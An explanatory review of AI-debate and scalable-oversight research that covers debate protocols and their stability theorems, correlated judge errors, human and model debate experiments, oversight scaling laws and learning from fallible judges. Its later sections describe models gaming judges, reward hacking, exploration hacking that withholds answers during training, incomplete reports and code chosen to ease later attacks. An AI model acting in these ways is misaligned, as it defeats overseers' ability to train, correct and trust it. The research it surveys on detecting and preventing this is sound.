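After the last split, a human judge decides the remaining claim, and the stake is 1.

Suppose *ρ* is 4, the argument has two levels, and Alice truthfully says that the main claim is true. Bob dishonestly gives it a probability of 20%. This cuts her average opening reward from 1/64 to a fifth of that, which saves him 0.0125. Alice then bets "too low" at a stake of 1/16. If Bob now estimates the subclaims honestly, the verdict is 1 and she gains 0.8/16 = 0.05. To stay consistent with his 20%, he has to distort his estimates of the subclaims, and at least one of them must be off by 0.2 if the argument is stable in the sense defined below. Alice picks that one. The stake at the next level is 1/4, so if he is honest there, he loses 0.2/4 = 0.05. If he keeps lying, some estimate must still be off by 0.05 when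 the judge decides at a stake of 1, and he loses 0.05 then. In all three cases, Bob loses four times what he saved.

When Alice lies, as in the 100-interval example, Bob knows that exactly one interval contains the smaller prime, but not which one. He therefore gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 99%. Alice chooses an interval and bets that 99% is too low. If she doesn't know where the prime is, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Betting that 99% is too high does no better. She also earned nothing at the start, because Bob gave "*N* is prime" a probability of zero.

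### How delicate an honest argument may be

Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument. Suppose a contract has 100 passages, all of them sound, and a single unsound passage would make the whole contract unsound. Bob claims that exactly one passage is unsound and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He is completely wrong about the contract, but his estimate for each passage is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has very little to gain by betting against him on any one passage.

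The honest argument therefore has to be stable. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most *ε* in Bob's probability for each subclaim make the verdict wrong with probability at most *ρε*. The contract has a *ρ* of 100, because errors of 1% can make the verdict certain to be wrong.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, contained a mistake in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. That version required errors to shrink from one level to the next. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an argument where 90% confidence in each subclaim should give 95% confidence in the conclusion. A majority vote among three true subclaims has this property if the doubts of Bob, the estimator, are independent. If he gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least two are false is under 3%.

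But Bob may also think the subclaims tend to fail together. If he gives a 5% chance to each of the three ways in which exactly two subclaims fail, each subclaim still has a 10% chance of failing, but the vote now has a 15% chance. The first version excluded such estimates by limiting the error in each probability given the earlier answers. The corrected definition allows them and limits only each subclaim's overall probability. Under this definition, the vote has a *ρ* of 1.5, and no decomposition whose verdict can change has a *ρ* below 1. The new version therefore lets errors grow by a factor of *ρ* per level and raises the stakes at the same rate, whereas the old stakes had to grow by at least 1/*ε*.

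The corrected theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and every step is *ρ*-stable, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by *ρ*^(*d*+1), plus a small margin *η*. This holds even if her arguments are obfuscated or unstable.

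Bob's reply is a circuit with O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/*η*²) gates, where *n* is the length of the question. Each gate may consult Alice's strategy, so the bound measures his effort relative to hers. It is useful only for small *q*, because Bob must represent a probability for every combination of answers to the *q* subclaims. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

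Together the two parts determine how often Alice is right. Suppose that all but a very small share of questions meet the conditions for completeness, so that honesty earns her at least (1 − 2*ε*)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. If she answers a share *γ* of the questions wrongly, a good Bob limits her average to at most (1 − *γ*)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) plus the margin *η*. She can therefore gain by answering more than a share 2*ε* wrongly only because of *η* and because training may stop slightly short of the best strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose these allowances so that they add at most 3*ε*, which makes Alice's answers right with probability above 1 − 5*ε*, or above 95% for *ε* = 1%. This probability is an average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't guarantee a right answer to any particular question.

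### Why the kind of equilibrium matters

This guarantee holds at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader (here Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) then chooses the best reply to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a leader who always plays rock is paper, but paper loses if the leader switches to scissors. Likewise, Bob's estimates are no longer guaranteed to work if Alice changes her strategy.

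A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. It gives a model a fixed target in training, whereas with a Stackelberg equilibrium the target moves every time the other model changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that Alice always learns from debates against a nearly best reply.

The theorem shows that a small circuit for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The proof builds Bob's estimates gradually, correcting them whenever Alice could tell them from the true answers. Each correction uses those true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable without further assumptions, and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

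In her reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes admired the formal work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She pointed out that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had always seen the difficulty as telling some honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge who rejects both avoids being deceived but learns nothing from the honest ones. Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that this protocol, like the original debate, requires the two debaters to have similar abilities.

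### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and gives a yes-or-no answer to each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A human judge decides the last subclaim.

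Their example is an AI agent that does social science research and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet both conditions. If fewer than 50 actually do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false claim by checking one of them at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers meet the conditions, a single false claim could have created the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

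*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this calculation to any rule for combining answers. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. The sensitivity *ρ* is the solution of a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints:

- Give each sensitive block a weight of at least 0, so that for every subclaim, the weights of all the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Then *ρ* is the largest possible total weight.

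The same number is also the solution of a "dual" problem, which gives Bob his strategy:

- Give each subclaim a weight of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then *ρ* is the smallest possible total weight.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight in the dual problem. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

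For a majority vote among 99 papers, the papers that Alice says pass all get equal weight, and the others get none:

| Papers that Alice says pass | Wrong answers needed to reverse the vote | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

Li and colleagues give the value for two thirds as exactly 4, ignoring rounding to whole papers. If the parties have agreed on a limit of 4, Alice can argue from 66 papers but loses if she argues from 50. The argument from 100 intervals has a *ρ* of 100 because a factor in any one interval refutes it, so Bob can object without knowing anything about factoring.

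The weights can differ. Suppose the conclusion also requires one premise, such as that all the papers study the right population. The premise alone is a sensitive block, so it gets a weight of 1, and *ρ* rises from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob then picks the premise about 20% of the time. The single-prover protocols for robust computations treat all answers alike, and a single pivotal answer breaks their assumption of robustness.

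Stability in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate is the same quantity, measured at the true answers instead of the ones Alice claims. Li and colleagues get stronger guarantees from it. Their guarantees hold for every question, and Bob's strategy is the same whatever Alice does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides, provided that the truth has an argument within the agreed limit and they repeat the debate often enough to make the chance of missing a lie negligible. Bob's calculation also avoids the factor of 2^(3*q*), at least for simple rules. With 99 subclaims there can be an enormous number of sensitive blocks, but in a majority vote the papers are interchangeable, so Bob can find the weights immediately. With an arbitrary rule, the linear program could be very hard to solve.

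### What 64 debates achieve

Suppose a paper makes 99 claims, each of which rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on another 99. The argument then ends in 99³ = 970,299 claims for a person to judge. With a *ρ* of 4 at each level, Bob reaches a false one with probability at least 1/4³, or one in 64.

Comparing 970,299 with 64 somewhat overstates the protocol's advantage. If Alice lies, 64 debates have only about a 63% chance of catching her, and it takes 293 to reach 99%. Each debate uses one human judgement, but Alice has to state and answer 99 subclaims at each of the three levels, and Bob has to work out his weights each time. As in the earlier protocols, an honest Alice must also predict the judge correctly every time. The doubly efficient protocol needs only one human judgement for the same argument, but its debaters have to work through all 970,299 claims.

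Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only question the judge can do much better. For *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, finding a lie takes a number of questions proportional to *ρ*^*d*, including any that Bob puts to the oracle himself. The bound applies to every argument whose final questions are all different, not just to the hardest ones. It holds even if Bob is honest, sees the entire argument in advance and can question Alice as much as he likes.

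The proof uses the weights on the blocks. If someone chooses 17 of the 66 papers at random and makes them false, a checker that reads one paper finds a false one with probability 17/66. So however the checker chooses its paper, there is some set of 17 that it hits no more often than that. With several levels, these probabilities multiply. A checker that asks *m* questions can tell the true case from some false one with an advantage of at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. To be right 99% of the time when *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, it needs at least 63 questions, about a fifth of the 293 that the protocol uses.

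### True claims with only delicate arguments

Both protocols reject some true claims. This can happen when exactly 50 of the 99 papers are sound, or when a conclusion needs every one of 100 steps. Like Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues consider it natural to distrust such fragile arguments. The fragility of these arguments is a good reason not to rely on them, but the overseer still doesn't learn whether the claims are true.

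A single debate can reward lying on such a question. An honest Alice always loses, because Bob objects to her delicate argument. If she can find a false argument that looks stable, with three levels and a *ρ* of 4, she may lose only one debate in 64. With enough repetitions she loses either way, so an overseer who cuts repetitions to save money would train her to prefer the lie.

More evidence can make an argument more stable. The first version of prover-estimator debate replaced each judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, following a method John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If the pieces share a source, they may all be wrong together, and the debate will support a false conclusion. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes the protocol unsafe, whereas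 a lack of stability only makes it less useful. Some knowledge may have no such evidence. Barnes mentions a model that learns to translate without seeing translated texts and may have no compact argument for why a sentence means what it does.

AISI notes that most real computations contain at least one unstable step, such as deciding how to interpret the question. It asks whether a protocol could require less stability if it only had to prevent intentional mistakes, since accidental ones tend to do less damage. It also proposes aiming for honesty instead of correctness, so that a model gives its real best guess when no argument can settle the matter.

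To get past the bound of *ρ*^*d*, a protocol would need something other than *black-box access to judgement*. Under black-box access, the parties learn about the judge only by asking questions, and any pattern of answers is possible. The proof relies on this freedom when it reverses the answers in one block and leaves all the others unchanged. If the parties had a readable description of how the judge decides, they could use algebraic methods such as those behind IP = PSPACE, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement. A weaker assumption is that the answers to different questions are connected, so that one false answer forces others to be false. Oracles that are low-degree polynomials have this property, but nobody has shown that a lawyer's opinions have anything like it.

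Li and colleagues also suggest using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, whose computing power is limited. In their protocol, Bob samples subclaims without trying to work out which are false, so he doesn't use this ability. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when the debaters would recognise a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians who follow a proof that a primality test works can usually tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so their failure to find an error is evidence that the proof is sound. They cannot do this with the 100 intervals, so their failure to find an error there gives a judge almost no evidence.

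## How far fallible judges can be trusted

The theorems about debate use the judge's answers as the standard of truth. If the judge is a lawyer who wrongly approves a clause, a protocol that works as intended will approve the contract that contains it. The overseer wants to know whether the clause is sound, so it matters how often the judge is wrong and on which questions.

If the judge makes even rare, random mistakes, the overseer needs many more debates. In the earlier example of the protocol by Li and colleagues, the overseer runs 293 debates and rejects the claim if Alice loses even one. If the judge errs at random in 1% of debates, an honest Alice loses at least one of the 293 about 95% of the time. The overseer could instead count how many debates Alice loses, since an honest Alice would lose about 1% and a lying one about 2.5%, but telling these rates apart with 99% confidence takes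 roughly 1,500 debates.

### Independent and shared mistakes

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority decision. Suppose 15 judges are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.6% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least eight judges err on the same question. If all 15 always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

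Real panels lie in between. Suppose one question in ten contains a trap that fools every judge, and on the other questions each judge errs independently one time in nine. Each judge is then right 80% of the time. The majority's accuracy approaches 90% as judges are added, but cannot exceed it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in nine language models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They judged 1,000 examples that 100 people had also labelled, and Kohli counted the majority view of the people as correct. The average correlation *φ* between two models' mistakes was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of effectively independent votes for *k* judges:

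*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

For nine judges the result is about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges made independent mistakes, the panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 examples, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar pattern among smaller models, where the best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%.

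*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often a whole panel is wrong at once. For example, if three judges are each wrong half the time and every pair errs independently, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none of them.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model grading other models overrates those weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it accepts wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. It underrates stronger models because it marks some of their right answers as wrong.

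An overseer can find some mistakes by looking for contradictions, such as when a model accepts both a statement and its negation. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this won't reveal a mistake that several models share if each is consistent about it.

### Evidence and questions that a debater chooses

Pieces of evidence can share errors, just as judges can. Suppose Alice supports a claim with 66 papers, 40 of which use the same faulty data set. If the judge can spot the fault in any of the 40, the overlap helps Bob, because a paper picked at random will be one of them about 61% of the time. If the fault can't be seen from the papers themselves, the judge approves all 40, and a false claim passes because it seems well supported. AISI lists the question of how to tell whether evidence is independent as an open problem, and notes that the answer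 may differ between experimental data and philosophical arguments.

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to their reliability when a debater can choose the question. Suppose a lawyer judges 99% of passages correctly but always misreads clauses with a double negative. If Alice needs one false answer among 10,000 to reverse the result, she can place it on such a clause. Bob finds the false answer and leads the lawyer to it, as the protocol intends, but the lawyer misreads the clause and rules for Alice every time.

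Using several judges doesn't correct an error they all make, as when every lawyer on a panel misreads double negatives. AISI notes that people's known biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. Citing Irving (2025), it asks whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit such a bias.

Debaters can also exploit judges' biases through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or keep the judge anchored to early information. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether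 or not that side was right. Only 30% of the people who read a rewritten debate could identify the manipulated side. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so unselected rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

People in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this gap may come from differences between the stories.

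### Checks that a person may get wrong

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes the judge's mistakes in the theorem itself. A person reviews a claim by a single model, one check at a time, and each check has two bounds:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.

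A false claim fails if the check would expose it and the person makes no mistake. This happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The upper bound assumes the worst case, where a mistake in the check always lets a false claim through.

The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the review runs out of time. They multiply the bounds of all the checks passed so far, and accept the claim once the product is no larger than the probability of error they will tolerate. The theorem guarantees that they accept a false claim with at most that probability, however the model adapts its answers. For a true claim, the guarantee also requires the model to answer each check adequately with probability at least *a*. The chance of acceptance after *n* checks is then at least (*ac*)^*n*.

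More checks therefore stop more false claims but also raise the risk of rejecting true ones. With *q* = 0.5, *c* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.99, a false claim survives six checks with probability at most 2.8%, but a true claim is guaranteed only a 50% chance of passing. A more careful reviewer can do better. In one of the paper's examples, a person checks a model's product of two 20 × 20 matrices by multiplying both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person carries out about 99% of these checks correctly, five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee a true claim a 91% chance of passing. Four checks would be too few to meet a 5% target for false acceptance, and six would be too many to meet a 90% target for accepting true claims.

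Multiplying the matrices directly would expose any error, but the example assumes that the person multiplies correctly only 93.8% of the time, which misses the 5% error target. The comparison depends on the assumed human error rates, since direct multiplication would also meet both targets if it were somewhat easier than assumed.

As in the single-prover protocols, random checks are unlikely to catch a single fault. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time with 90% reliability. To keep the chance of accepting a schedule with one fault below 5%, the organiser must require 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes them all is then less than one in 10¹⁵.

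The bound *c* must hold after every possible conversation, including those where the reviewer has made unnoticed mistakes. If 5% of reviewers misread the notation every time, the average reliability is still 95%, but a false claim can get past those reviewers however many checks they run. The bound must also hold against a model that words accurate answers confusingly. Something in the task has to justify *q*, such as a random draw from a complete list of requirements. Follow-up questions the reviewer thinks of don't count unless they have their own bound, but the reviewer can mix them with random checks.

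The paper doesn't measure *c* for people. Its simulations use AI verifiers that ask free-form questions and don't follow the theorem's acceptance rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any revision. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right.

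### Experiments with one adviser and with two debaters

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate without such an advantage did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

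More recent experiments with human judges favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing the cases. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Each question had two possible answers, so people did only modestly better than guessing even after a debate. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

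The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but reduced that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The panels also showed that similar judges can mislead each other. In discussions among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

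*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Judges saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, then decided whether the answer was right. In consultancy the stronger model defended its answer, while in debate a critic also said whether it agreed with that answer. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge who approves every answer scores badly.

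| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain of debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
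| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped judges approve fewer wrong answers when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

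None of these debaters had been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers.

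This worked only with a limit on the length of critiques, set at 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing more. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

### As the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success falls as the overseen system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight. The Guard had to identify a secret killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a backdoor in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-play. From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

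1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points lower therefore wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences.

They used the fitted lines to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The chain works only if every step does. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general rating, they estimated success at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors and 9.4% for preventing escape. Debate's higher figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. All four estimates are extrapolations, because nobody ran the full chains.

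Later experiments suggest that the size of the gap between judge and debaters does not by itself predict whether debate will help. In the table above, the first pair has the smallest gap in solving ability but gains 14 points, while the second has a larger gap and gains nothing. Carro and colleagues considered the gap widest for people and small open models, yet people gained from debate and the small models did not. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was exploited sooner, but that giving the first debater a rebuttal offset this.

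### Which premises the experiments test

The theorems assume that the judge is right, and the experiments measure whether that is so, but on a different task. In the theorems, the judge answers only the small question that remains at the end. In most of the experiments, the judge reads a whole exchange and decides who is right, which leaves much more room for rhetoric to sway the verdict. Results from such experiments therefore don't refute the theorems or confirm that people judge single steps reliably.

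In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument, which is closer to what the theorems assume. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The theorems also assume that the honest side plays well. Elasky and colleagues test part of this assumption by measuring whether a critic can recognise wrong answers, and Kenton and colleagues test whether training produces useful critics. No experiment can establish soundness against every dishonest strategy. Haiku rejected 94% of Sonnet's answers when Sonnet was told to defend a wrong option, and 91% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. These figures cover only two sets of instructions, and a trained model might find a better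 attack.

None of these experiments limited how sensitive an argument could be to a single error, although the recent debate theorems depend on such a limit. They also used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. For a question such as whether a contract clause is fair, there may be no better standard than the lawyer's own judgement, so nobody could measure how often she is wrong.

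## Steering a system by training on verdicts

An overseer learns from a correct verdict whether one answer was acceptable. To steer a system, the overseer has to turn many verdicts into lasting behaviour, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This can fail even if every verdict is correct, because the verdicts cover only the answers the model gave, and many different answers may earn the same reward.

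### Learning from an unknown judge

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues drop this assumption and treat debate as *online learning*, in which a learner answers a series of questions and improves along the way. Each round has three steps:

1. A question arrives, and Alice answers yes or no.
2. Alice and Bob take turns giving arguments, Alice for her answer and Bob against it.
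3. The judge considers the question and the arguments and returns a verdict of yes or no.

The debaters start with a set of possible judges and don't know which one they face. The right answer to a question is the one Alice can defend against every reply, so the judge determines which answers are right. The debaters see only the verdicts, which can differ from the right answers when a debater argues badly. A round counts as a *mistake* if Alice's answer is wrong.

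Under the usual reward, Bob wins when the verdict goes against Alice. But if Alice knew how the judge decides, she would win every round, so in the worst case Bob does equally badly with every strategy, including giving in every time. Suppose the same question comes up in every round and Alice can use either of two arguments. After the strong argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies. After the weak one, the judge follows Bob. If Alice picks her first answer and argument at random, she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument a quarter of the time. If Bob then gives in, the verdict confirms her answer and she never changes it.

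Lechner and colleagues therefore judge Bob by his *regret*, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. Bob now contests every answer he can refute, and Alice loses 1.5 rounds on average before she finds the right answer and the strong argument. In general, the number of mistakes is at most Alice's losses plus Bob's regret.

### When cooperation works better

Regret is not always a good enough target. In another example, the answer to one question is unknown, but the judge always gives the right verdict on it, whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is "no", but only one of Alice's two arguments for "no" will hold up, and she can't tell which. If every round brings a new question of the second kind, she loses half the debates whatever she does.

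Her worst-case regret is therefore half the rounds, and she can guess at random on the first question forever without increasing it. If that question comes up in every round, she answers it wrongly half the time. Cooperating debaters, who choose their arguments together to learn the right answers, would make at most one mistake, because the first verdict shows them the right answer.

In Lechner and colleagues' example, Alice can minimise her worst-case regret without learning anything. She can also minimise it while remembering the first verdict, in which case she makes at most one mistake. The example therefore doesn't support their description of learning as impossible for opposed debaters in such cases.

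Cooperation is also hard to reward, because the debaters are supposed to minimise mistakes but neither they nor the overseer can tell which answers were mistakes. Rewarding them for agreeing with each other would bring back the danger that they tell a consistent set of lies.

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues determine exactly how many mistakes the best strategy without random choices must allow for. Imagine an adversary who picks each question and each verdict as the rounds go by. At least one possible judge must remain consistent with all the verdicts. At the end, the adversary names the consistent judge under whom the debaters made the most mistakes. The *debate learning dimension* *d* is the number of mistakes the adversary can force:

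*d* = sup over *T* of min over *q* of max over *h* of m(*h*, *q*)

Here *T* is the adversary's plan for every move the debaters might make, *q* is one course of play under that plan, *h* is a set of right answers consistent with the verdicts in *q*, and m(*h*, *q*) is the number of Alice's answers in *q* that are wrong according to *h*. If *d* is infinite, no such strategy can guarantee any limit on mistakes.

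Suppose there is one question and 200 possible arguments. The right answer is "yes" if any of them convinces the judge and "no" if none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they know the answer after 100 rounds. If Alice alternates between "yes" and "no" until then, she makes exactly 50 mistakes, which is also the dimension here.

### What a few misjudged rounds cost

Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in up to *k* rounds. In the example with 200 arguments, an adversary can use these errors to return "no" the first *k* times the convincing argument comes up, so the debaters have to try each argument more than *k* times. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every *d* there is a set of judges for which any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*.

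They also give a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. It runs 4*k* copies of the learner, answers by majority vote and passes each verdict to one copy chosen at random, so *k* false verdicts reach at most *k* copies. When the majority is wrong, at least 2*k* copies are wrong, and at least *k* of those have never received a false verdict. The new verdict goes to one of them with probability at least 1/4. A copy that has received only true verdicts makes at most *d* mistakes, so verdicts can correct such copies at most 4*kd* times in total.

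In standard online learning, the learner is told the right answer after every round. If it can guarantee at most *L* mistakes when all these answers are true, it can guarantee at most *k* + O(√(*kL*) + *L*) mistakes when *k* of them are false, where O hides a constant factor. With *L* = 50, *k* = 1,000 and a constant of 1, the bound is about 1,270 mistakes. With *d* = 50 and the same *k*, the debaters in the example can be forced to make about 50,000 mistakes.

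A standard learner's error rate eventually falls to the rate of false answers, but the debaters' error rate may stay far above it. If the judge errs in 1% of the first 100,000 rounds, the proof by Lechner and colleagues implies that the debaters can still be wrong in about 37% of them.

The adversary does this by placing the errors where a true verdict would have settled the question. Random errors in 1% of rounds would do far less damage in this example, because the convincing argument would usually still get a "yes". A systematic blind spot is more dangerous, because a lawyer who always misreads double negatives would reject the convincing argument every time if it contained one.

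Frequent errors can be harmful even if nobody times them to do damage. In another of the paper's examples, each question allows four combinations of arguments. Three lead to the right verdict and one to the wrong one, and the debaters can't tell which. If the judge never errs, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average. But if the judge gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever the arguments, the right verdict appears with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts are then no more informative than coin tosses, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

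### Answers that a model withholds

Lechner and colleagues assume the learner is trying to find the right answers. A model with other aims might try to control what training teaches it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) is named for a strategy in which a model deliberately changes what it tries during training to influence the result. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model tries. A model that gives its best answer once in a billion attempts has only a 0.1% chance of giving it at all in a million attempts.

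If the model avoids every high-reward answer, the reward stays flat and training seems to have failed. A model can also let its reward rise for a while but steer training towards a worse strategy than it could have learned. Or it can reach almost the highest possible reward with a strategy that suits its own preferences and violates the developer's intent, in which case the overseer can't see the problem in the reward curve.

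A sound debate protocol doesn't prevent this, because the answers the model does give may be correct. Suppose Alice finds ten legal violations in a company's records but reports only three. All three are real, so Bob can't refute them, and the overseer rewards her for an incomplete report. The equilibrium theorems don't cover this case either, since they assume that each debater tries to maximize its reward.

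AISI lists preventing exploration hacking in debate as an open problem. It suggests letting debaters extend a solution that is correct but not the best, so Bob could earn a reward by adding the other seven violations. But if Bob is a copy of Alice and shares her aim, he may leave them out too.

### A free choice among acceptable answers

A model that gives only answers of the highest quality may still have many to choose from. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) consider a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice may be sound, even though the model consistently avoids mentioning something the researchers have overlooked. A model that writes code could choose working programs that make a later attack easier.

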